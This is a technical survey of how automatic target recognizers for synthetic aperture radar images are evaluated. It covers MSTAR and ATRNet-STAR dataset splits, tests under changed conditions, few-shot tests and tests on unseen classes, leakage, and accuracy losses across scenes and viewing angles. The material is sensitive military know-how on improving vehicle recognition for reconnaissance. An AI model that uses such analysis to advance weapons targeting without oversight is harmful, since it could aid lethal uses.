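# Testing target recognizers with few examples, under changed conditions and on unseen classes

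## What a target recognizer does and what the three tests ask

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the task of naming an object from a sensor image of it. A target recognizer is a model that does this. It takes a chip, which is a small image cut out around one object, and outputs a class name such as "T-72 tank". The sensor is usually a radar, which works at night and through cloud, and the object is usually a vehicle or a ship. Uses of ATR include military reconnaissance and monitoring ship traffic and fisheries.

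Recognizers do very well on the field's standard test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on radar chips of ten vehicles from MSTAR, a public American dataset from the 1990s. The network correctly identified 99.1% of new MSTAR chips of the same ten vehicles, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The radar was pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training chips and 15 degrees for the test chips, and little else differed between the two sets.

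In use, that recognizer may face three situations that the 99.1% result doesn't cover. The aircraft may fly a steeper pass, with the radar pointing down at 45 degrees. The user may want to add an eleventh vehicle from five images. Or a vehicle that isn't in the library may come into view. Researchers have a separate test for each situation.

A changed-condition test keeps the same classes but alters the angle, the scene, the sensor or the vehicles' fit-out, and measures how much accuracy remains. Researchers call these extended operating conditions (EOC), as opposed to the standard operating conditions (SOC) of the 99% result. A few-shot test gives the model a handful of labelled examples per class, called the support set, and measures how well it classifies other images of those classes. A test with ten classes and five examples of each is called "10-way 5-shot". An unseen-class test uses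 objects from classes absent from training, and the correct answer is "unknown".

### What a radar image shows

A radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. The longer its antenna is relative to the wavelength, the finer the detail it can resolve. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* calculates that a satellite working at a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead uses a short antenna that collects echoes at many points along a flight path, and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them all. The MSTAR radar, carried on an aircraft, resolved about 30 cm this way.

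A SAR image looks like a grainy grey photograph, but its brightness shows how much of the radar pulse came back. According to Alaska Satellite Facility's *How do I interpret SAR images?*, smooth surfaces such as calm water reflect the pulse away and appear black, while rough ground scatters some of it back and appears brighter. The corners of human-made objects return the pulse straight to the radar and appear as bright spots. A vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright points, called scattering centres, with hardly any outline. It casts a dark shadow on the side away from the radar, where no pulse reached the ground. The rest of the chip is clutter, which means echoes from grass, soil, trees and anything else that is not the object.

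Two angles describe the radar's view of an object. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points. The azimuth is the direction from which the radar views the object, from 0 to 360 degrees around it.

On flat ground, an object of height $h$ casts a radar shadow of length $h/\tan\theta$, where $\theta$ is the depression angle, so a steeper view shortens the shadow. An off-road car 1.88 metres high casts a shadow of about 7.0 metres at 15 degrees, which is longer than the car, and 1.1 metres at 60 degrees. Between 17 and 15 degrees, the shadow only grows from 6.1 to 7.0 metres. A steeper view also increases layover, in which a tall object seems to lean towards the sensor because its top is closer to the radar than its base and so returns an earlier echo.

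Azimuth matters because a flat side or a corner gives its strongest echo only when it faces the radar. The Alaska Satellite Facility gives an example from Brooklyn, where neighbourhoods with north-south streets look bright because their buildings stand square to the beam. When a tank turns by 40 degrees, some of its bright points disappear and others appear.

It is less clear how far a vehicle has to turn before its image changes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that even relatively small changes of azimuth or depression angle may alter the dominant scattering centres. Bhanu and Jones (1999), in *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, reported that after a small change of depression angle, or with the turret rotated, scattering centres stayed within about one pixel of their old positions and within about ten percent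 of their old strength. Both can be true if some scattering centres move and enough of the others stay in place. The two-degree change of depression angle in the standard MSTAR test therefore looks easy.

### From a scene to a name

A radar on patrol produces scenes rather than chips, so a recognition system must first find the vehicles in them. Zhou and colleagues trace the classic design to a system that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. A fast prescreener discards most of the scene and keeps regions that might hold a target, a discrimination stage removes those that turn out to be natural clutter, and a classifier identifies what is left. Researchers now group the first two stages as detection and call the last classification.

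Detection is difficult. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, describe full scenes that cover a square kilometre or more, against a few hundred square metres for a chip. A prescreener run on 100 MSTAR clutter scenes picked out 1,160 target-like chips, including small buildings, trees, rocks and bits of fence. A classifier in the field would have to handle any false alarms that the prescreener passed on. In the benchmark chips, someone has already found the vehicle and cut it out, so the 99.1% was measured as if detection were perfect. The three tests also concern only classification.

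Most recognizers are closed-set classifiers, which means that they choose one name from a fixed list for every input. The network first turns the pixels into features: a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that summarizes the chip. Call this list $z$. For each class $k$ the network then computes a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k,$$

a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ that it learned in training. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

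$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the shares come to about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the recognizer picks the first class. Training adjusts the weights and the network that produces the features until the correct class gets a large share on the labelled chips. The shares add up to 100% whatever the chip shows, so the recognizer assigns a listed class even to an object that isn't on the list.

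This procedure does not restrict the features to the vehicle, so the network can also use the clutter or the shadow if either helps to tell the training classes apart.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on vehicles comes from three collections. One is MSTAR, named after the American military research programme that produced it, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The programme's aircraft flew near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips in the public release. Most papers give 14,557, which excludes the 2,539 chips of SLICY, a test object made of simple geometric shapes.

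*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ten classes as two main battle tanks (the T-62 and T-72), two wheeled personnel carriers (the BTR-60 and BTR-70), an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Some pairs are closely related, while others would be hard to confuse.

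Papers often describe MSTAR as a single grass field, which is roughly right, since about three quarters of the vehicle chips come from Eglin. The BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 were imaged only at the Alabama site, six of the other vehicles only at Eglin, and the T-72 at both. The site alone therefore narrows down the class, and Ramirez and colleagues caution that the separate collections may skew results. Only four of the ten vehicles have chips at angles of 30 and 45 degrees, which limits what anyone can learn from MSTAR about a large change of view.

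SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment, addresses a different shortage. Flying a radar is expensive and simulating one is cheap, so its makers used computer models of MSTAR vehicles to simulate radar images that pair with the measured ones. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how they set the doors and hatches on each model to match photographs from the original collection, since even a small hatch affects the echo at a wavelength of about 3 cm. The dataset has ten vehicle types and 2,690 images. Networks trained on measured chips reach near-perfect accuracy on measured test chips, but despite this matching, networks trained only on simulated chips do dramatically worse on them. The makers also removed the last layer of a network trained on measured chips and plotted the features of every image. Chips of the same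 vehicle mostly clustered together, but the simulated ones tended to lie beside the measured ones without quite overlapping.

ATRNet-STAR is the newest of the three and by far the most varied. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built it at China's National University of Defense Technology to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 models of civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles, imaged by a drone-mounted radar in five scenes. All 40 models appear in the city, factory and sand scenes, and 11 of them appear in the woodland and bare soil scenes.

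| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types | 10 in the usual test | 40 |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |
| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Radar bands | X | X and Ku |
| Polarizations | 1 | 4 |
| Scenes | grassland | 5, from bare soil to city |
| Position of the vehicle | centre of the chip | random offset |
| Vehicle chips | 14,557 | 97,375 |

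For the dataset in the last row, Liu and colleagues give a total of 194,324 images and describe it as ten times the size of its predecessors. Shaya points out that this total counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems: slant range, which places each echo by its distance from the radar, and ground range, which projects that distance onto the ground. The dataset's official user note, *ATRNet-STAR-1.0使用说明* (2025), lists 97,375 ground-range and 96,949 slant-range images, which add up to the published total. The two counts differ slightly because annotators labelled the two versions separately.

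Even 97,375 overstates the number of separate looks at a vehicle, because each look appears in four polarizations (combinations of horizontal and vertical orientation for the outgoing and returning waves). Counting only the chips with horizontal orientation both ways, ATRNet-STAR has 24,361 looks. That is somewhat under twice as many as MSTAR, spread over four times as many vehicles. Outside the city, the radar sampled azimuth only every 30 degrees. ATRNet-STAR's advantage is much more its range of scenes and depression angles than its size.

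### Why one good score does not imply another

The results so far suggest treating new conditions, new classes and scarce labels as separate requirements. Zhou and colleagues group all three under one, which they call adaptability and generalization.

Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on ten networks, under matched and changed conditions. SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) that had learned from radar images, came first when test and training conditions matched, with 96.4%. On new scenes it fell to 19.5%, and four other networks beat it. A vision transformer (ViT) came last under matched conditions, with 76.4%, and first on new azimuths, though with only 29.0%, but it was the worst of the ten on new scenes. In these tests, robustness to one change of conditions did not predict robustness to another. A change of dataset can also lower near-perfect scores.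 In *SAR Database Construction for Ground Targets at Multiple Angles*, Zhu, Geng and colleagues (2022) found that standard networks that scored nearly 100% on MSTAR stayed clearly below 90% on the vehicles recorded by their own drone-borne radar.

*MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) already listed the variations that a fielded system would meet, including turret position, partial concealment and differences between vehicles of one type. It also noted that a method which matches against measured examples can handle only the situations in its reference library. To address this, the MSTAR programme predicted signatures from physical models. Today's networks learn from measured examples, so this limitation seems to apply to them in full.

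A few-shot test leaves much larger gaps between training angles than the standard test does. With roughly 300 training chips per vehicle, MSTAR covers the full circle of azimuths in steps of little more than one degree, so almost every test chip has a near neighbour in training. Five evenly spaced examples are 72 degrees apart, so most test chips show the vehicle from a side the model has never seen. High accuracy with 300 examples is therefore poor evidence about accuracy with five. In one ATRNet-STAR experiment with 50 classes, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each halving of the data lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. A good few-shot score also doesn't show how well the model would do in a new scene if the five examples come from the same flights as the test chips.

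Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure how a recognizer handles unseen classes, because it doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer. A closed-set classifier with 99.1% accuracy on its ten vehicles mislabels any vehicle outside those ten, however accurate it becomes on them. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio made unseen classes part of a benchmark by extending SAMPLE with the rest of the public MSTAR data. One of their concerns was out-of-library confusers, which are objects from classes absent from training that the recognizer should decline to name. A rejection score means little without the accuracy on known vehicles, because a model that answers "unknown" to everything rejects every confuser but is useless. The tests also interact, since a model may be unable to distinguish a known tank at a steep new angle from a vehicle that wasn't in its training data.

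## Choosing the test conditions and splitting the data

To design a changed-condition test, the tester first lists what could differ between the training images and the images the recognizer will process in use. The tester then decides which of those conditions the training set will cover, changes the others one at a time, and finally changes several together. Much of this method goes back to the MSTAR programme of the 1990s.

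### What can vary

Wise and colleagues sort the conditions in the public MSTAR data into three groups: target, sensing and environment. Liu and colleagues planned ATRNet-STAR around almost the same three groups.

The target group has the finest divisions. Two T-72 tanks may be the same build with different serial numbers, or different versions of the design. They may also differ in configuration, which is the equipment the crew has fitted, such as fuel barrels or reactive armour. A single tank's articulation, the position of its moving parts, changes when the crew turns the turret or opens a hatch. Wise and colleagues also list prior probability, which is how often each kind of object turns up. A test set with equal numbers of every class makes all classes equally likely, which a real patrol would hardly ever encounter.

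Sensing covers the depression angle, azimuth, radar band, polarization, resolution and noise. Keydel and colleagues also include the squint angle, which is how far forward or backward the radar looks from straight sideways. The environment is the ground and whatever stands near the vehicle. A building can block the pulse before it reaches the vehicle (occlusion), and the echo of a nearby tree can land on top of the vehicle's (layover).

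Whether a condition is standard or extended depends on the training set. A depression angle of 30 degrees is an extended condition for a network trained only at 17 degrees, but a standard one for a network trained at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The label "standard" therefore covers very different tests. In MSTAR, the training and test images differ by two degrees in depression angle. In ATRNet-STAR, every scene, depression angle, band and polarization appears in both the training and the test set.

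### How the MSTAR programme tested

The extended conditions that Keydel and colleagues described in 1996 were meant to reflect real battlefields and to test the programme's method of predicting radar images from physical models.

According to *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023), the programme distinguished four sets of conditions. The operating conditions are everything a system would meet in the real world. The test conditions are the part of these that evaluators manage to reproduce, so a test can show only part of a system's usefulness in the field. The training conditions are those of the training images, and the modelled conditions are those that a model-based system can predict. A test can measure extensibility, which is how well the system works under conditions beyond those of its training.

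To measure extensibility, the Air Force Research Laboratory divided the operating conditions into standard and extended. Developers used part of the standard data for training and checking their own work. The evaluators kept the extended data secret from the developers.

He and colleagues cite two papers from 1998. Ross, Worrell and colleagues set out standard experiments on the public MSTAR images, and Mossing and Ross evaluated how sensitive recognition performance was to the extended conditions. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) drew general principles from three years of the programme's evaluations, including that the evaluation should be independent. An evaluator who doesn't build the recognizer has no reason to favour conditions that suit it.

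Military evaluations also counted false alarms on confusers, which are objects a system could mistake for targets. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, gives the usual estimate of the false-alarm rate as the number of times the system declares a target that isn't there, divided by the number of confusers. AdaptSAPS, the test kit that Wise and colleagues released in 2003, uses three MSTAR objects as confusers: the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL-131 truck and the geometric test object SLICY. The usual ten-class test treats the same bulldozer and truck as classes to name, so it has no confusers.

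### The usual splits

The MSTAR rows below follow *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which lists the images of each vehicle. The ATRNet-STAR rows follow Liu and colleagues and give counts of ground-range chips.

| Split | Training images | Test images | Training chips | Test chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR standard, 10 classes | 17° | 15° | 2,747 | 2,425 |
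| MSTAR depression, 3 classes | 17° | 30° | 896 | 863 |
| MSTAR depression, 3 classes | 17° | 45° | 896 | 909 |
| MSTAR depression, 4 classes | 17° | 30° | 1,195 | 1,151 |
| MSTAR versions, 4 classes | one vehicle per class, 17° | two other BMP-2s and five other T-72s, 15° and 17° | 996 | 3,569 |
| ATRNet-STAR SOC-40 | random 70% | remaining 30% | 68,091 | 29,284 |
| ATRNet-STAR SOC-50 | random sample, combined with MSTAR's ten classes | same mixture | 18,071 | 17,603 |
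| EOC-Scene | sand, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 77,791 |
| EOC-Depression | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 24,361 | 73,014 |
| EOC-Azimuth | 0–60° | 60–360° | 18,636 | 78,739 |
| EOC-Band (no city) | X band | Ku band | 27,711 | 27,763 |
| EOC-Polarization | horizontal both ways | the other three | 24,361 | 73,014 |

In the standard MSTAR split, each class is a single physical vehicle that appears in both the training and test sets. The 2,425 test chips show ten vehicles that the training images already cover from nearly every direction. A score of 99% is therefore weak evidence that the network would recognize a different T-72, even one of the same build.

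The depression-angle tests have three or four classes because only the 2S1 howitzer, the BRDM-2 scout car, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun and one T-72 have images at the steeper angles. Guessing gets 33% with three classes and 10% with ten, so the ten-class score is the wrong baseline for these tests. Fu and colleagues provide a proper baseline by also testing the same network on the same three vehicles at 15 degrees, using 822 chips.

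The version test does not isolate the effect of vehicle version. Wise and colleagues label the two extra BMP-2s as ordinary vehicles with different serial numbers. One extra T-72 differs in its fuel barrels, and the other four are different versions of the tank, one of which also has barrels. Those four come from the Florida flights, whereas the training T-72 comes from Alabama, so a drop in accuracy on them could be due to the version, the site or both. The BRDM-2 and BTR-70 are in the training set but not in the test set, so they serve only as possible wrong answers.

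The effect of articulation is even harder to isolate. MSTAR has 743 chips of vehicles with moved parts, all taken at 30 or 45 degrees and in a different scene from the chips of the same vehicles in their normal state. Testing a network trained at 17 degrees on these chips would change the angle, scene and turret position at once.

ATRNet-STAR allows cleaner comparisons, but EOC-Scene changes the azimuths and the training set size as well as the scene. Sand supplies 15,360 (40 vehicles × 4 depression angles × 12 azimuths × 2 bands × 4 polarizations) of its 19,584 training chips. Most vehicles therefore appear in training from only 12 directions at each depression angle. The city test images are taken every 5 degrees, so most of them fall between the training directions. EOC-Scene also has less than a third as many training chips as SOC-40, and accuracy on ATRNet-STAR falls as the training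 set shrinks. A fairer baseline for EOC-Scene would be a network trained on an equally small sample from all five scenes.

One pair of counts in the table is probably a misprint. EOC-Depression and EOC-Polarization have identical ground-range counts, but their slant-range training sets differ (22,206 and 24,246 chips). A single polarization should make up a quarter of the 97,375 chips, or about 24,344, so the error is more likely in the depression row.

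### One change at a time, then several

Military testers commonly change one condition at a time, according to Higdon. They start from a baseline, such as a T-72 on grass with its turret forward, and collect images from many directions. They then turn the turret by 30 degrees, repeat the collection, and turn it back before changing anything else, so that any loss in performance has one known cause. The drawback, Higdon points out, is that testers seldom if ever try complex combinations of changes.

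Single changes don't determine what a combination will do. Suppose a recognizer gets 95% at baseline, 80% at a steeper angle and 70% in a new scene. If the losses add up in percentage points, it will get 55% when both change. But accuracy can't fall below zero however many changes pile up, so Higdon recommends logistic regression, which works with the odds of a correct answer. With two changes, it takes the form

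$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_{12}x_1x_2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $x_1$ is 1 at the steeper angle and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ does the same for the new scene. The last term, the interaction, is the extra effect of having both changes together. If it is zero, the formula predicts 33% for the combination, far below the 55% from simple addition. If it isn't zero, the answer could be almost anything. Tests that change one factor at a time never include a case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, so they can't measure it.

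A factorial design tests every combination of factor settings. With $k$ factors at two settings each, that takes $2^k$ conditions, so three factors need 8 and six need 64. A fractional design tests only a chosen subset. For three factors, a tester could use the baseline and the three conditions in which two factors change together. This takes the same number of conditions as testing the baseline and three single changes, but each factor is changed in two conditions instead of one. However, the measured effect of each factor then also includes the interaction between the other two.

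AdaptSAPS uses both approaches on a small scale, though its task is only to say whether a chip contains a target. Training uses 72 chips of one T-72 and 72 chips of natural, even ground such as grass. A baseline mission presents T-72s under extended conditions, with moderately difficult clutter and SLICY as the only confuser. The "hard clutter" mission changes only the clutter, which becomes small buildings and similar isolated objects. The last mission combines other combat vehicles, the hard clutter and all three confusers. By contrast, none of ATRNet-STAR's five extended tests deliberately pairs a new scene with a new angle, although a recognizer used in a new place would probably encounter both.

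More conditions usually mean fewer images for each, which makes the scores less certain. For an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $n$ images, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way on the 120 images of an AdaptSAPS mission, and 2 points on the 863 chips of the 30-degree MSTAR test. The MSTAR figure is optimistic because the formula treats each chip as a separate trial, while the chips show only three vehicles.

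### Near-identical views in training and test

The easiest way to split a dataset that comes as a single pool is to shuffle the images. With radar images, this puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, because neighbouring images show the same vehicle from almost the same direction. A network can then score well by memorizing particular views. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the recognizer during training.

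SOC-40 looks exposed to this problem. Liu and colleagues split the images at random in a ratio of 7 to 3, and they mention no step that kept related images together. If each of the four polarization chips from one look had an independent 70% chance of going into the training set, the three companions of a test chip would all be in the test set with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. About 97% of the test chips would therefore have at least one companion in training that shows the same vehicle in the same place, from the same angles and in the same band. Test chips from the city would usually also have neighbours in training that are 5 degrees away.

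The published results don't show how much this raises the scores. Networks trained on one polarization do far better on the others than on new scenes or azimuths, so the companion chips probably help a good deal. If so, the best network's 96.4% on SOC-40 is better read as an upper limit for unfamiliar looks under familiar conditions. An inflated baseline would also exaggerate the losses in the extended tests, which researchers measure from it.

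The remedy is to keep all chips from one look in the same set. Keeping whole flight legs together would be stricter, because the drone flew polygons around each scene and one straight leg covers many vehicles from one direction. Testing on a different vehicle of the same type is stricter still, and MSTAR allows this for the BMP-2 and the T-72.

EOC-Polarization's test chips come, by design, from the same looks as its training chips and differ only in polarization. This isolates the effect of polarization well, but it doesn't measure accuracy on a new look in a new polarization. EOC-Band probably has a similar overlap, since the drone carried antennas for both bands.

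Leakage can also come from outside the image. The headers of MSTAR files record the site, time and position of each collection, and some vehicles appeared at only one site. Wise and colleagues removed from the headers any answers that a system in the field wouldn't have, and asked users not to exploit the remaining details.

### Tuning on the test set

A developer who tries many versions of a network and reports the one with the best test score has in effect trained on the test set, even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tests each on 120 images. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 95% by luck. Real versions make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

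A developer who picks the version of a network that does best at 45 degrees has used the 45-degree images to choose it, so those images no longer test the network under a new condition. Developers should make such choices on a separate validation set, drawn from the training conditions and split with the same care about neighbouring views. ATRNet-STAR's official splits have only a training and a test part, so users have to set aside a validation set themselves.

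The MSTAR programme guarded against tuning by keeping the extended data secret, but the public release ended that protection. In a survey of recognizers tested on MSTAR, Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) says one of the dataset's deficiencies is that everyone knows the test images in advance. Even a careful newcomer probably inherits some tuning, because earlier researchers kept the network designs and crop sizes that worked on the same chips.

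### Incompatible set-ups

Kechagias-Stamatis found more than 17 kinds of standard trial and more than 33 kinds of extended trial in the MSTAR literature. Liu and colleagues also mention more than 50 set-ups. Two papers can therefore both report "ten-class accuracy" or results on "version variants" after running different tests.

A ten-class test may use one BMP-2 and one T-72, as Fu and colleagues do, or three of each, which raises the number of test chips from 2,425 to 3,203. For the version test, Fu and colleagues use the BMP-2, T-72, BRDM-2 and BTR-70, but the version test that Kechagias-Stamatis's survey lists as the most common has the BTR-60 and T-62 instead of the last two. The survey also gives 878 chips for the three-vehicle test at 45 degrees, while Fu and colleagues and Wise and colleagues both give 909. Researchers also crop the chips to different sizes, which changes how much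 background the network receives.

In November 2000 the Pentagon asked its working group on target recognition for guidelines on officially approved problem sets. Simonson, Meredith and colleagues (2002), in *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments*, describe the aim as fully documented data that would give everyone a consistent basis for testing. The variety of MSTAR set-ups suggests that academic users never adopted such a standard. A practical minimum is to publish the list of files in each part of the split, because a phrase such as "trained at 17 degrees" leaves out the vehicles' serial numbers and how the images were cropped.

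### Simulated noise and blanked pixels

Public MSTAR images include few of the harder conditions, so researchers often create their own by altering the standard test chips. The usual methods in Kechagias-Stamatis's survey are to add random noise at a tenth to ten times the signal's power, blank out 10% to 50% of the target, or coarsen the resolution from 0.3 metres to as much as 0.7 metres. These tests are easy to run and change one factor by a known amount, but the altered chips still show familiar vehicles from familiar angles.

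Blanking part of the image is a poor imitation of a vehicle behind a tree because it only removes signal. In the real scenes of ATRNet-STAR, the shadow of a building or roadside tree weakens the vehicle's echo, while layover from nearby trees adds echoes that don't belong to the vehicle. A network that still works when bright points are missing may fail when false ones appear. Keydel and colleagues included both occlusion and layover in 1996, but the blanking test covers only occlusion, and crudely. Liu and colleagues left simulated noise and occlusion out of their benchmark and included real obstructions from the city, factory and woodland in the EOC-Scene test set.

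## Measuring how much accuracy is lost when conditions change

On ATRNet-STAR, the best networks lose a modest share of their accuracy when tested on a new radar band or polarization, but more than half of it on a new scene or viewing angle. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on each split. The table shows the best network in each test and the range across all ten. Random guessing among the 40 vehicles would be right 2.5% of the time.

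| Test | Best network | Its accuracy | Range over ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions (SOC-40) | SARATR-X | 96.4% | 76.4–96.4% |
| New band | SARATR-X | 89.2% | 60.9–89.2% |
| New polarization | SARATR-X | 84.6% | 49.0–84.6% |
| New depression angles | ConvNeXt | 43.1% | 21.8–43.1% |
| New scenes | HDANet | 33.6% | 12.9–33.6% |
| New azimuths | ViT | 29.0% | 14.9–29.0% |

HDANet, which scores highest on new scenes, learns to outline the vehicle as well as classify it. The table slightly understates the loss in accuracy, because a user has to choose one network before the conditions change. A user going by scores under matched conditions would choose SARATR-X, which gets 39.9% on new depression angles and 26.4% on new azimuths.

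Some of each loss comes from having fewer training chips, whatever the new condition is. SOC-50 gives a rough idea of how much, because its training and test conditions match and it has only 18,071 training chips for 50 classes. SARATR-X gets 85.2% on it. The band test has 27,711 training chips and the polarization test about 24,000, so the smaller training sets alone could explain most of the loss in both.

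The drop in accuracy on new scenes is too large for that explanation. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on the scene split and got 96.8% accuracy on held-back chips from the training scenes, but 22.8% on the new scenes. The training set was evidently large enough for the model to learn to recognize the vehicles in familiar places, and part of the drop comes from the background around them.

Networks that find vehicles as well as name them show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues scored six of these by average precision, which penalizes both missed vehicles and false alarms. The best score fell from 95.5% under matched conditions to 87.5% on a new band, 37.2% on new scenes, 33.5% on new depression angles and 28.7% on new azimuths.

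### Which views and scenes cost the most

The azimuth test trains on views between 0 and 60 degrees and tests on the rest of the circle. ConvNeXt's accuracy varies a good deal between sectors:

| Test azimuths | ConvNeXt's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60–120° | 26.2% |
| 120–180° | 13.5% |
| 180–240° | 19.9% |
| 240–300° | 10.6% |
| 300–360° | 36.6% |

The networks do best in the two sectors that border the training views. The sector from 180 to 240 degrees is the farthest from those views, yet nine of the ten networks do better there than in either sector beside it. This is probably because the sector is exactly opposite the training views. A vehicle is roughly a box, so it lies at the same slant in the image when the radar looks from the opposite side. Symmetry may also explain why all ten networks do best between 300 and 360 degrees, since a view from 330 degrees is close to a mirror image of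 one from 30 degrees. The angle between two views is therefore a poor guide to how different they look.

Some of the published woodland scores are inconsistent with the overall scores. Liu and colleagues give ConvNeXt 17.9% in the city, 14.4% in the factory and 4.2% in the woodland, with 16.5% overall. Shaya counts 41,901 city chips, 31,843 factory chips and 4,047 woodland chips in the test set, so the overall score implies about 18% in the woodland. That is close to the 20.0% that Shaya measured there with a similar network. The other six networks with single-digit woodland scores have the same mismatch. One possible cause is that the woodland scores are averages over all 40 classes, although only 11 appear in that scene. HDANet's woodland score of 27.6% is consistent with its overall score, so the woodland is probably only somewhat harder than the other scenes.

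Two of the ten networks use the echo's phase (the point in its cycle at which the wave returns) as well as its brightness. One of them, LDSF, came second on new scenes with 29.7%, but got only 28.3% on new depression angles. The other, MS-CVNet, came third on new scenes and last on new depression angles. Liu and colleagues explain that phase helps separate a vehicle from clutter but is more sensitive to a change of angle. They found no method that works well under both kinds of change.

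### How a steeper view changes the image

According to Zhou and colleagues, a change in viewing conditions can make images of the same vehicle less alike and images of different vehicles harder to tell apart. Simple geometry gives a rough idea of how large this effect is when the depression angle changes.

On flat ground, a vehicle of height $h$ casts a shadow $h/\tan\theta$ long at depression angle $\theta$. A vehicle 2.4 metres high casts a shadow about 9.0 metres long at 15 degrees.

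Layover grows as the view gets steeper. The roof is closer to the radar than the ground directly beneath it by $h\sin\theta$. Moving along the ground by a distance $d$ towards the radar shortens the distance to it by $d\cos\theta$. The roof's echo therefore lands on the patch of ground for which the two are equal:

$$d\cos\theta = h\sin\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = h\tan\theta.$$

| Depression angle | Shadow length | Shift of the roof towards the radar |
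|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.0 m | 0.6 m |
| 17° | 7.9 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.2 m |

In the standard MSTAR test, the roof moves by about 9 centimetres between training and test, well below the radar's resolution of 30 centimetres. Between 15 and 60 degrees, the shadow shortens by 7.6 metres and the roof moves by 3.5 metres, more than 20 times the resolution of ATRNet-STAR. If a network had learned the shape of a long shadow, or the spacing between the bright points of the roof and wheels, neither feature would be present in the 60-degree image.

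In the depression test, ConvNeXt trained at 15 degrees scores 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. These results don't show whether 60 degrees is hard because it is far from the training angle or because steep views are hard in themselves.

### Accuracy against the angle gap

Shaya's November 2026 experiment separates the two by varying the training angles. ATRNet-STAR has four depression angles, which give 14 possible training sets of one, two or three angles. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small three times on each set and tested it on every angle left out.

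Each network trained on 230 chips per class, split equally between its training angles. Without this limit, a network with three training angles would also have had three times as many chips as a network with one, and any improvement could have come from either the extra angles or the extra chips. The limit is about as high as the data allow, since one vehicle has only 236 training chips at 15 degrees.

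Accuracy averages about 57% when the nearest training angle is 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Within each gap, the number of training angles makes little difference:

| Gap to nearest training angle | One training angle | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| 30° | 39.3% | 36.8% | – |
| 45° | 26.0% | – | – |

Shaya puts the loss at 15 to 20 percentage points of accuracy for every 15 degrees between the training and test angles. That fits the step from 15 to 30 degrees, but accuracy falls only about 13 points in the next step. A proportional loss describes the results better, with each 15-degree step removing about a third of the remaining accuracy. Networks trained at one angle average 87% on held-back chips from that angle, 58% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. The 87% may be somewhat high if the held-back chips include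 near-copies of training chips, and the 26% comes from only two combinations of angles.

Accuracy depends on the angles themselves as well as the gap between them, ranging from 36.7% to 72.5% at a gap of 15 degrees. Networks transfer best between 30 and 45 degrees, with 71% to 72% in both directions. A network trained at 45 degrees gets 41.6% at 60 degrees but 47.4% at 15 degrees, which is twice as far away. Shaya suggests that the shadow, the layover and the strongest scattering centres all change fastest at the steep end, but has not tested this. The geometry above shows the reverse for the shadow, which shrinks by 4.8 metres between 15 and 30 degrees and by only 1.0 metre between 45 and 60. Layover does behave as Shaya suggests, moving the roof by 0.7 metres over the first of those steps and 1.8 metres over the second, so it is the better candidate if the explanation is geometric.

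#### Why more training angles did not help

When the number of training chips is fixed, adding an angle leaves fewer chips for the others. A network trained on 230 chips per class, all at 30 degrees, is 71.0% accurate at 45 degrees. Accuracy falls to 63.9% if half of those chips are replaced with chips from 15 degrees, which are 30 degrees from the test angle and so less useful for learning that view.

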